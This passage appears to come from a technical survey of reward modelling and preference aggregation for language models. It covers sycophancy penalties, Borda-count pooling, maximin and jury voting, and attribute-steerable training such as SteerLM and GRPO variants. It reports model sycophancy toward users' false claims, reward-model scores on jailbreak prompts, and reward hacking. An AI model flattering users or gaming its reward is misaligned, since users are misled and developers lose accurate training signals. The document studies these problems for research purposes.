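Warmth is a harder case because people can reasonably differ over how much sympathy they want. Cheng and colleagues' results on tone suggest that a model can be warm without endorsing what the user did. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more sycophantic.

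Scoring dimensions separately can introduce the same problem, depending on how each dimension is defined. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They wrote grading rubrics that emphasised or suppressed each value and used them to train a small Llama model. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect was modest, and values picked at random moved sycophancy in both directions. Still, a developer who adds a "supportiveness" dimension should check whether its judge rewards agreement with false claims.

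The best argument for scoring these qualities separately is that doing so exposes bias. OpenAI had no score for sycophancy in its release process, so good results on other measures outweighed the testers' unease. A separate score could have shown that the model was agreeing more often with false or harmful claims while overall approval stayed high. Developers can use such a score to monitor the model or block a release without making it a setting users can adjust.

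They can also train against it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy:

λ = max(0, β log[m(agree) / m(correct)])

In the wine example, a λ of 0.41 cancels the raters' preference and returns the policy to agreeing 20% of the time. The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy that was there before RLHF, which is most of it if Yang and colleagues are right. The researchers haven't tested this minimal penalty in training, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman where a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

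Penalizing a model for agreeing with a user's false beliefs requires a way to detect agreement and a way to tell which beliefs are false. Training will exploit the detector's mistakes, as it does with any learned score. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 test items, but it used an assessment of whether each of the user's claims was valid. A developer can look up whether alcohol disturbs sleep, but when a user describes a quarrel with a friend, the grader has only one side of the story, and somebody still has to decide who was in the wrong.

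## Combining the preferences of people who disagree

No fact settles whether S or D is the better answer. If eighty people want S and twenty want D, a developer who trains on their pooled votes has to combine their preferences. The Bradley–Terry loss does this automatically, using a rule the developer may never have considered.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes the rater's identity, the instruction a rater received when some were asked to judge helpfulness and others harmlessness, and even random errors of judgement.

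Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This saves most students a little reading, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

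### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a long-established voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating another response:

B(a) = average of P(a over b) across all other responses b

Here P(a over b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b.

The proof extends the balance of forces that fixed the reward gap between S and D. With more than two responses, the forces on a response a balance when

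Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a over b)

where both sums run over all the other responses. The left side is the total of a's predicted win rates, and the right side is the total of its actual ones. A response with a higher reward has higher predicted win rates against the field. Since the predicted and actual totals match, it must also have a higher Borda count.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of sampling every pair, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Real data only approximate these conditions. If raters see some pairs more often than others, those pairs count for more, so the choice of pairs can change the ranking.

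The Borda count can also disagree with majority rule. This example comes from one of the proofs, with its proportions turned into a hundred raters. The columns for raters give the value that each group places on a response:

| Response | 60 raters | 30 raters | 10 raters | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

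A has the highest average value and beats both B and C by 60 votes to 40. But B gets the highest reward because it beats C by 90 to 10, so the policy learns to give B. If the developer had left out C, which loses to both, the policy would have learned to give A instead.

### Strong and weak preferences

With only two answers, S and D, the Borda count is the share of votes, so S gets 80% and D gets 20%. Suppose the 80% who prefer S value it at 1 and D at 0, while the 20% who prefer D value it at 10 and S at 0. The average value is 0.8 for S and 2.0 for D, but the pooled reward still puts S ahead by ln 4, so a policy trained with a weak KL penalty gives almost everyone S.

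A better way of fitting the reward wouldn't help. If the twenty valued D at 1 instead of 10, D's average value would be only 0.2, but no vote would change. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that learns only from anonymous pairwise choices can always rank responses by average value, even with unlimited data.

They also show that the Borda count in effect replaces each person's value for a response with a percentile, the share of responses that the person likes less. The twenty rank D first, so it gets the same percentile from them whether they value it at 1 or at 10. This discounts strong preferences, which is bad for the students who need the grant. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too. The figure of 10 also assumes that different people's values share a common scale, which pairwise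 votes don't provide.

Suppose people's values for each response differ from its average only by independent errors that have the same distribution for every response. Then, under a mild further condition, the pooled reward ranks responses by average value. The case against pooling therefore depends on people disagreeing systematically.

### An incentive to misreport

Under the Borda count, people can sometimes get a better result by voting insincerely. Suppose sixty raters rank S first, a medium-length answer M second and D third, while forty rank M first, S second and D third. S has a Borda count of 80% and M has 70%, so S gets the highest reward. If the forty instead vote for D over S, although they prefer S, the Borda count of S falls to 60% and their favourite, M, wins. This wouldn't work with only two answers.

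Siththaranjan and colleagues consider this a vulnerability of RLHF. A contractor judging strangers' prompts has little to gain from exploiting it, but organised users of a chatbot that learns from feedback might have more reason to try. For example, a company might want the chatbot to stop recommending a competitor.

### Detecting disagreement

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each response a range of possible values instead of a single score. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and predicts

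P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a has a mean of 2 and b has a mean of 1, the model predicts that 76% of raters will pick a when both standard deviations are 1, but only 59% when both are 3. A second version spreads each response's probability over ten evenly spaced values.

A large standard deviation indicates that a response's value depends on something missing from the input. For a whole dataset, the researchers calculate r², the variance of the responses' means divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within a response. An r² of 1 would mean that hidden context has no effect.

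The researchers tested this on comparisons collected by Anthropic, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The criterion was mostly predictable from the prompt alone, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. In the mean-and-deviation version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The ten-value version showed the same pattern.

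The distributions also helped with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. The ten-value version did so for 32.1% when the researchers scored each response by the mean of its distribution, but for only 13.4% when they used the bottom 1%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2% with either scoring method, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

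The test mixed two criteria that often conflict, so disagreement was probably easier to detect than it would be among ordinary raters. A large standard deviation also doesn't show who disagrees or why, and careless voting could produce one. The cautious score doesn't settle the choice between S and D. It penalises any answer that some people dislike, so it might favour a medium-length answer that nobody minds.

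### How much average value pooling can lose

So far we have assumed that each person always picks the answer they value more, however small the difference. If people choose less consistently when they care less, the votes carry some information about how strongly they feel. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give each person their own Bradley–Terry model and study how much average value a training method can still lose. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method delivers.

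Their values run from 0 to 1, and a parameter, here called γ, sets how consistently people choose. At γ = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. Dividing the example's values by ten fits them to this scale, so the eighty value S at 0.1 and the twenty value D at 1. The eighty then pick S 62% of the time and the twenty pick D 99.3% of the time, so over many votes S and D each get almost exactly half.

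The twenty people's preferences are ten times as strong as the others', but they move votes only about four times as far from an even split, by 49.3 percentage points compared with 12.2. This just offsets being outnumbered four to one, so the total vote is about even. A developer who sees only that total can't tell that D is worth 0.2 on average and S only 0.08.

Gölz and colleagues use a population like this one to prove a limit on every method. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

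(γ/2) × (1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ))

which is about 2.5 at γ = 5. In the worst case, people get about 40% of the average value they could have had. Recording several choices from each person might allow a method to do better, because it could look for patterns in one person's votes. But the same limit still applies to most standard voting rules.

Standard RLHF can lose more. Without a KL limit, its worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to γ and at most in proportion to γ². With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially. In an example by Gölz and colleagues, raters mostly compare A and B with a popular response C, which the reference policy almost never gives. A majority mildly likes A, and a small minority loves B. B wins slightly more often against C than A does, so the reward model ranks B above A. Since the KL limit keeps the policy from giving C, the policy chooses B, although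 A is worth far more on average.

This requires the compared responses to be very different from the reference policy's own. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the two match, which is closer to common practice.

They also study Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on win rates instead of individual scores. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the same KL limit would beat in more than half of comparisons. Its distortion never exceeds the limit given by the formula, so no method can offer a better guarantee from one comparison per person. This guarantee covers average value but does not protect minorities. If the votes split 80 to 20, Nash learning also favours S.

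### Protecting the group that does worst

A developer might care more about whoever does worst than about the average. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove a minimum for how much a group loses when developers train on everyone's pooled votes. The loss is the gap between the pooled policy and the best policy for that group, both measured by the group's own reward. The minimum rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters shrinks. They call this an impossibility result, meaning that a single pooled reward can't serve every such group as well as a policy of its own would. It doesn't show that the pooled policy is a bad compromise.

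Their alternative is to sort raters into groups and learn a reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each rater to whichever reward model best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats. It needs a record of which choices came from the same person, but no information about what distinguishes the groups. Reinforcement learning then finds the group with the lowest expected reward at each step and updates the policy to increase that group's reward. This is called a maximin objective because it maximises the minimum expected reward across groups.

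In the first experiment, 80% of simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while the maximin policy produced positive, short ones. This is an easy case because a review can be both positive and short, whereas no answer can be both S and D.

In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different preferences. The pooled reward model predicted one group's choices 70.4% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42.0% when that group was outnumbered ten to one. On three sets of preferences, GPT-4 judged the trained policies against the starting model from the smaller group's point of view. Policies trained with the pooled reward on ten-to-one data won 45–46% of the time, while the maximin policies won 56–60%. However, the maximin reward models appear to have been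 trained on equal groups, and policies trained with a pooled reward from equal groups won 52–54%. The test also used only 50 prompts.

Maximin gives an odd result for S and D. If a policy gives D with probability p, the eighty get an average value of 1 − p and the twenty get 10p. The worse-off group does best when these are equal, at p = 1/11. The policy therefore gives D only about 9% of the time, because the twenty value it so highly that a small chance of getting it gives them the same average value as the eighty. If they valued it at 1, they would get it half the time. The result depends on how the two groups' scales compare, and pairwise votes don't provide that information.

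Group size has no effect on this calculation. One person in a hundred would have as much influence as the other 99. This protects small groups with a real need, but also small groups of careless or malicious raters.

### Evidence from PRISM

Simulated raters disagree because researchers program them to, so studying real disagreement requires data that records who made each choice. The PRISM dataset (Participatory, Representative and Individualised Human Feedback) was built for this purpose. According to *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs* (Diaconescu, 2026), PRISM's raters scored responses from 0 to 100, and their full history amounts to about 26,762 choices between responses. Because the data links scores to individual raters, researchers can study one person's tastes across several prompts.

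Diaconescu reports that PRISM's preference labels vary with raters' demographics and values. Careless clicking can't easily explain this, because it would push votes towards an even split whatever the raters' values. The disagreement is also concentrated on certain subjects. Diaconescu's thesis separates uncontested questions, such as which shoes are most comfortable, from sensitive ones, such as why there are religious wars, and from prompts that are close to harmful. People's values conflict mainly over the last two kinds.

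An average difference between groups may still predict little about an individual. Diaconescu adjusted the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B to suit each PRISM user. This raised the probability of the user's preferred response more than that of the rejected one in about 60% of 197 cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The sample was too small to show that personal adjustments worked better than one adjustment for everyone.

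### The case for conditioning

The argument for conditioning a model on the user or the setting needs four premises:

1. People's preferences differ systematically.
2. No single ranking can serve all of them well.
3. The system can know the relevant difference when someone uses it.
4. Acting on that difference is legitimate.

PRISM supports the claim that people differ systematically, at least on contested subjects, but this doesn't mean they differ on every prompt. Some of the twenty votes for D may be mistakes, and a system that treated them as lasting preferences would give those people longer answers they never wanted. Developers can check for such mistakes by asking people to repeat their choices and by testing whether someone's earlier choices predict later ones.

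For S and D, the cost of a single ranking is easy to calculate. This table uses the original values, with the eighty valuing S at 1 and the twenty valuing D at 10:

| What the system does | Value to each of the 80 | Value to each of the 20 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone S | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gives everyone D | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Gives D one time in 11 (maximin) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
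| Gives each person their preferred answer | 1 | 10 | 2.8 |

Choosing one answer for everybody, or choosing at random, can't match the last row, but a different answer might come close. Without knowing anyone's income, the college chatbot could mention the Pell Grant to everyone in one sentence, which would take high-income students a few seconds to read and tell low-income students what they need to know.

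Some questions need a shared answer. An online community needs one moderation rule, and a hospital needs one policy for allocating organs. If an AI system helps to write these rules, giving each person the version they prefer only postpones the disagreement, so the developer has to find a fair compromise.

The last row of the table also assumes that the system can identify who wants which answer. Suppose it recognises 14 of the 20 people who want D but mistakes 8 of the other 80 for them. Then 14 people get the wrong answer (6 who want D and 8 who want S), compared with 20 if everyone gets S. If it mistakes 16 of the 80 instead, 22 people get the wrong answer, which is more than if everyone gets S. By the values in the table, the average would still rise from 0.8 to 2.04, but a developer who has only votes doesn't know those values. New users are the hardest case because they have no history.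 If they know how much detail they want, asking them avoids the guesswork.

A system should not act on every preference. If it conditioned its answers on a user's wish to hear that wine helps sleep, for example, it would still be sycophantic, but toward one user instead of the majority. Inferring users' traits raises another problem, because a system that guesses a student's income to mention a grant could use the same guess to decide what to sell them.

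Competition might limit that kind of exploitation. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, model several AI providers that each want to influence what users do, such as a drug company whose medical chatbot favours its own products. Users pick the provider that serves them best. The main condition is that some mix of the providers' aims approximates each user's interests. If that holds and providers can personalise, every stable outcome gives each user nearly as much benefit as a perfectly aligned model would with only the information all the providers share.

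If each provider must offer everyone the same model, some stable outcomes give users almost no useful information. A provider might withhold a fact because it dislikes what some users would do with it, which also keeps it from everyone else. This is a substantial argument for personalisation, but it assumes that users can tell which model helps them most. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues trusted the sycophantic models more, so users may well choose the wrong provider.

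### Voting by jury

A developer can also keep one answer for everyone and use a better procedure to choose it. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a jury of reward models, each representing a particular person. The language model writes several candidate responses, each reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. When society's values change, the developer collects a few comparisons from new people and adds those people to the jury, without retraining the language model.

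Anyone with access can see the compromise by checking how each juror ranked the candidate responses, and the developer can change the jury or the voting rule. Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first choices. Adding a near-copy of one response doesn't change the outcome, which is useful because language models often write several similar responses.

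Freedman tested the idea on simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, whose moral values she specified by hand. Juries of 30 chose responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules usually picked the same winner in seven of the nine pairings of century and question. When the jurors came from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one question. On gender equality and marriage, instant-runoff voting most often chose the sixteenth-century juries' favourite, while the Borda count chose the twentieth-century juries' favourite.

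The voting rule therefore has the most influence when people disagree most. Three questions and invented jurors can't show how often this would happen in practice, but the developer would have to justify the rule as well as the choice of jurors.

A jury that reflects the population doesn't help the twenty people who want D if S and D are the only candidates. Every one of Freedman's rules picks S by 80 votes to 20. The twenty can do better only if the language model generates another answer that enough of the eighty would accept, or if the developer gives minorities extra weight. A jury also needs a reward model for each juror, which requires the same kind of data as personalisation. When nobody else has to read the answer, as with a question about how to sleep better, the developer could use those reward models to give each juror the answer they prefer.

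## Splitting the reward into separate dimensions

Learning a reward model for every juror or user takes a lot of data. A developer can instead score each answer on a few qualities, such as brevity and thoroughness, and weight those qualities differently for each user. The eighty and the twenty might agree that S is brief and D is thorough, and disagree only about which quality matters more.

### Scores, weights and the Pareto front

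A vector reward gives each response a list of scores, one for each of k dimensions:

r(x, y) = (r₁(x, y), …, r_k(x, y))

Reinforcement learning needs one number to maximise, so developers usually scalarise the vector with a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_k r_k(x, y)

Suppose S scores 1 for brevity and 0 for thoroughness, and D scores 0 for brevity and 1 for thoroughness. If brevity has weight w and thoroughness has weight 1 − w, S gets a total of w and D gets 1 − w, so S scores higher whenever w is above one half. If a developer fixes w for everybody, the result is an ordinary scalar reward, but letting each user set w can give both groups the answer they want.

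A third answer, M, is a compromise that scores 0.4 on both dimensions. One response dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one, and the Pareto front is the set of responses that no other response dominates. S is briefer than M but less thorough, and D is more thorough but less brief, so all three answers are on the front. But no value of w between 0 and 1 makes M the best answer, because M's weighted total is always 0.4 and the better of S and D always gets at least 0.5.

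This is because M falls below the straight line between S and D. A policy that gives S half the time and D half the time averages 0.5 on each dimension, which beats M, but that doesn't help a person who reads one answer and wanted something in between. If M scored 0.6 on both dimensions, it would lie above the line and win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. A rule that maximised the lower of the two scores would pick M even at 0.4, since S and D each score 0 on one dimension.

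RLHF's KL penalty softens the result by keeping the policy from always giving the highest-scoring answer. With equal weights and a reference policy that gives the three answers equally often, the optimal policy gives M 31% of the time at β = 1, 16% at β = 0.1 and 0.3% at β = 0.02.

### How raters score attributes

In *HELPSTEER*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 raters in the United States grade 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness was the overall judgement. Correctness meant that a response had no errors and covered everything the prompt asked for, and coherence meant that it was clear and consistent. Complexity ranged from language a child could follow to language for experts, and verbosity measured the amount of detail. Raters graded each response by itself, so four responses took four judgements, while comparing every pair would have taken six.

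*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a second dataset, which has 10,681 prompts with two responses each and at least three ratings of each response. This table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in both datasets. The last column gives the raters' agreement in the second dataset, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement, HelpSteer2 |
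|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Helpfulness and correctness are nearly the same dimension. In the first dataset, the four other attributes together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its correlation with helpfulness), so coherence, complexity and verbosity add almost nothing. There would be little data for training separate helpfulness and correctness controls, because raters seldom scored a response high on one and low on the other.

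Verbosity is a better candidate for a control, since it barely correlates with helpfulness in HelpSteer2. Raters may not care about length, or some may find long answers more helpful and others less, so that the two effects cancel in the average. A control would matter most in the second case.

HelpSteer2 can't settle this, because its high agreement comes partly from filtering. Agreement on helpfulness was initially 0.47. The researchers and their data vendor then clarified the instructions, removed raters who consistently disagreed with others, and kept the three closest of up to five sets of ratings. They also dropped pairs where the remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. About half of all the ratings were excluded. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreement reflects individual preference rather than error, so a rater who reliably graded D above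 S might have looked like a bad rater. The dataset therefore has separate ratings for each quality, but those ratings are still averaged across people.

The HelpSteer2 reward model outputs five numbers and learns to match the ratings by minimising squared error. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these numbers have a fixed scale, so a 4 on one prompt means the same as a 4 on another. A Llama 3 70B model trained this way got 88.8% on the first RewardBench, while the same base model trained on the first HelpSteer dataset got only 66.1%. Both datasets split the reward into the same five attributes, so the difference must come from the responses and the quality of the labels.

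### SteerLM

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaces reinforcement learning with imitation. It trains a model on good and bad responses, each labeled with its attributes, so that users can later ask for the attributes they want. The method has four steps.

First, a language model learns from human ratings to predict a response's attributes. Dong and colleagues used Open Assistant, a dataset whose contributors had rated responses on 13 attributes. They kept seven, including quality, humour and toxicity, and converted the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9. The predictor reads a prompt and a response and writes a line such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".

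Second, the predictor labels the training data. This let the researchers add 348,600 conversations from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that has comparisons but no attribute ratings. The predictor also relabels the Open Assistant responses, which evens out differences between strict and lenient raters.

Third, a new model learns to write each response given its prompt and label:

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | v, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

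Here v is the list of attribute levels, x is the prompt and yₜ is the response's t-th token. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning except that the model is also conditioned on v, so it learns to write weak answers only when they are labeled as weak.

Fourth, the model writes new responses given labels that set quality to 9, and the predictor grades the responses. The model then trains on these responses using the predictor's grades as the new labels, so a failed attempt at quality 9 might become an example of quality 5.

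S and D can both go into the training data, S with a low verbosity label and D with a high one, so D no longer becomes rare when a majority prefers S. The method fixes the failure that pooling causes, provided that the disagreement is about one of the labelled attributes.

Bayes' rule describes what a perfectly trained model would do. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues write it as

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) P(y | x)

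where a is the requested set of attributes. This looks like the formula for the best RLHF policy, with the probability that a response has the requested attributes in place of exp(r/β). Suppose a model without labels writes S and D equally often, and the predictor gives S a 90% chance and D a 10% chance of counting as short. A request for a short answer should then produce S 90% of the time. No β pushes this towards certainty.

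The original training method doesn't check that the model reaches this target. Wang and colleagues' revision, SteerLM 2.0, checks by sampling ten responses to each prompt. For example, a model that gives S only 60% of the time when asked for a short answer might produce six S and four D. SteerLM 2.0 weights each sample by its target probability divided by its current probability, which is 0.9/0.6 for S and 0.1/0.4 for D. S then makes up 90% of the total weight, up from 60%, so training makes S more likely and D less likely.

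### Directional Preference Alignment

A SteerLM user can request a combination of attribute scores that no answer can satisfy. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with maximum helpfulness and almost no verbosity. A few words may not be enough for a helpful summary, and a model that wasn't trained on that combination may respond unpredictably.

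Their alternative, Directional Preference Alignment, asks for a trade-off instead of a result. The user supplies a direction v, which is a list of weights whose squares add up to 1, and the model tries to maximise

R(x, v, y) = v₁r₁(x, y) + … + v_k r_k(x, y)

A weight can be negative. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity, an answer that scores 80 for helpfulness and 70 for verbosity gets a reward of 64 − 42 = 22. A shorter answer that scores 60 and 20 has the higher reward, 48 − 12 = 36. The direction goes into the system prompt as ordinary text.

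Training starts with a reward model that scores several attributes. The system draws a prompt and a direction at random, and the language model writes n responses to that combination. The reward model scores each response, and the system uses the direction to combine those scores into one number. It then adds the highest-scoring response to a training set, along with its prompt and direction. This selection step is best-of-n sampling with a different reward for each direction. Fine-tuning the language model on the training set completes one round, and later rounds repeat the process with the updated model.

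Some available answer always scores highest for a given direction, so a user can't ask for the impossible. But if the weights are positive, that answer is never M. SteerLM users can ask for M by its scores, (0.4, 0.4), but they can ask for (1, 1) too, which no answer achieves. A direction also doesn't specify an amount, so the same −0.6 for verbosity could produce two sentences on one prompt and two paragraphs on another.

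Wang, Lin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to follow different trade-offs between helpfulness and verbosity. They started from the same supervised model as Zephyr-β, which was then trained on preferences with DPO. They report effective control over the trade-off and performance competitive with DPO. In their example, Zephyr-β summarises *Romeo and Juliet* in 869 characters, while their model uses 140 when given the direction (0.8, −0.6) for helpfulness and verbosity. For a fair comparison, Zephyr-β should also be told to be brief.

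### Rewarded soups and related methods

Rewarded soups put the control in the model's weights. As Wang and colleagues describe the method, developers train a separate policy for each reward and then average the policies' parameters in the proportions a user wants:

θ = v₁θ₁ + … + v_kθ_k

θ₁ might come from training for brevity and θ₂ from training for thoroughness. If a parameter is 0.2 in the first model and 0.6 in the second, a user who wants 75% brevity gets a model in which it is 0.3. The combined model can respond to any prompt without another round of training.

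Averaging the two models' parameters is different from choosing between their answers at random. Averaging might produce an answer like M, but the formula doesn't guarantee this, because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its parameters. Wang and colleagues mainly object that developers have to store k language models and compute a new combination for every new set of weights.

Rewards-in-Context puts reward values in the prompt and trains by supervised fine-tuning, much as SteerLM does. MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimisation) adapts DPO to several rewards and trains a separate policy for each set of weights. Preference vectors also steer the model through its parameters, but they add scaled changes to one model instead of averaging several models.

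### Comparisons with PPO and DPO

Dong and colleagues presented SteerLM as an alternative to RLHF and reported that people and GPT-4 preferred it to RLHF models. Their test used 80 prompts. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of ChatGPT-3.5 in both orders and scored them from 1 to 10. The largest SteerLM model, with 43 billion parameters, scored 104.2% of ChatGPT-3.5's total.

The open RLHF baseline, a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained by the Open Assistant project, was weak. It scored 94.2%, while the project's model without RLHF scored 93.2%, so reinforcement learning had hardly improved it. SteerLM also started from a different base model, which could account for some or all of its lead.

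ChatGPT-3.5 was a stronger RLHF competitor. Twelve volunteers ranked its answers against those of SteerLM and one other model, which gave SteerLM an estimated 59% win rate over ChatGPT. The confidence intervals for the two models' ratings overlapped widely, and SteerLM's answers were much longer, averaging 1,906 characters to ChatGPT's 1,193. ChatGPT also had a different base model and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

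The same experiments include a better-controlled comparison between SteerLM and plain imitation. A model fine-tuned on Open Assistant without attribute labels got 79.7% of ChatGPT-3.5's score, and adding the human labels raised this to 96.2%. Switching to the predictor's labels later added 4.6 points, and the final step of training on the model's own samples added 0.5. Labels therefore help a model learn from data of mixed quality, which is an advantage over supervised fine-tuning that RLHF shares.

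The first HelpSteer paper included a stronger baseline. Wang and colleagues trained SteerLM, PPO and DPO models from Llama 2 70B and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 scores out of 10. PPO raised the supervised model's score from 6.29 to 7.21. SteerLM scored 7.54, and 62.9% of the time volunteers preferred its answers to PPO's. PPO also used five times as much computing power as SteerLM.

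But the methods learned from different preference data. PPO used HH-RLHF's comparisons, while SteerLM used the new HelpSteer ratings as well as Open Assistant's. Without the HelpSteer attributes in its labels, SteerLM's score fell to 6.90, below PPO's and slightly below the 6.98 that DPO scored with Open Assistant data. Most of SteerLM's advantage apparently came from the new ratings.

HelpSteer2 (Wang et al.) removed this difference by using the same reward model for all the methods and Llama 3 70B as the base for all the policies. In this table, TruthfulQA measures how much probability a model assigns to true answers. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are win rates judged by a language model, and the AlpacaEval rate is corrected for length.

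| Model | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9% | 39.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2% | 42.5% |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2% | 39.9% |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1% | 39.3% |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9% | 39.1% |

SteerLM 2.0 did best only on MT-Bench, which the researchers also used when choosing which version of each model to keep. On the other three tests, it did slightly worse than the supervised model. PPO did best on AlpacaEval, but its score fell on TruthfulQA. DPO did best on TruthfulQA and Arena-Hard. Several of these differences are within the margin of error.

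The evidence therefore supports the claim that SteerLM can compete with PPO and DPO while being simpler to train than PPO, but not the 2023 claim that it beats RLHF in general. Even the narrower claim may depend on the implementation. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its version of SteerLM, which differed from the original in several ways, drifted far from the supervised model and produced text with very high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigned it very low probability. DPO did not have this problem. Researchers still compare against SteerLM, for example in *Steerable by Design* (2026), where they fine-tuned a small model on lists of attributes and levels in the same style.

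The HelpSteer2 comparison also didn't test steering. For PPO and iterative DPO, the researchers combined the reward model's outputs into one score, 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, with no weight on complexity or verbosity. For SteerLM, they requested 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 for complexity and verbosity on every prompt. The results therefore compare ways of producing one good default. A user who wants D instead of S might reasonably accept a slightly lower MT-Bench score for a verbosity control that works.

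### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

Umer and colleagues (May 2026) keep reinforcement learning and try to stop any one dimension from dominating it. Their reward model compares pairs of responses on three dimensions, which it learns from preference data instead of from named ratings. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses, and the model works out how well each does against the others on each dimension. Ordinary GRPO would turn each response's reward into a single advantage. Here, the system calculates a separate advantage for each dimension:

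A_l(i) = (s_l(i) − mean of s_l) / (standard deviation of s_l)

where s_l(i) is response i's average score against the rest of the group on dimension l. It then adds up the advantages across dimensions, with equal weights in the main experiments.

Suppose the first of two responses scores 0.1 against the second's −0.1 on each of two dimensions, but −0.8 against 0.8 on a third. Adding the raw scores gives −0.6 and 0.6, so the second response wins. With only two responses, normalisation turns every score into 1 or −1. The first response then gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the second gets −1, so the first wins. If the third dimension tracked length, padding an answer would no longer outweigh the other two dimensions.

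The same step can also magnify noise. If two responses are equally accurate but the model's scores for them differ by 0.001 through error, normalisation turns those scores into 1 and −1. The researchers suspect this is why six dimensions did slightly worse than three.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with this method won 56.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, while GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward won 41.9% and DPO won 40.3%. With one dimension instead of three, the method won 44.2%, so most of the gain came from the extra dimensions rather than the change of reward model. Normalising all the dimensions together lowered the win rate to 52.3% and lengthened the average response from 1,600 tokens to 2,104.

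Umer and colleagues also claim that this structure resists reward hacking. In their proof, they consider a policy that improves on one dimension and gets worse on all the others, and they show that its total advantage is lower than a balanced policy's if its weighted losses are larger than its weighted gain. This follows directly from the assumption. A policy that gains 1 on one dimension and loses 0.6 on each of two others has a lower total than the balanced policy, but one that loses only 0.4 on each has a higher total, and training will favour it. An ordinary weighted sum would rank these policies the same way. The proof doesn't show that real exploits usually lose more than they gain.

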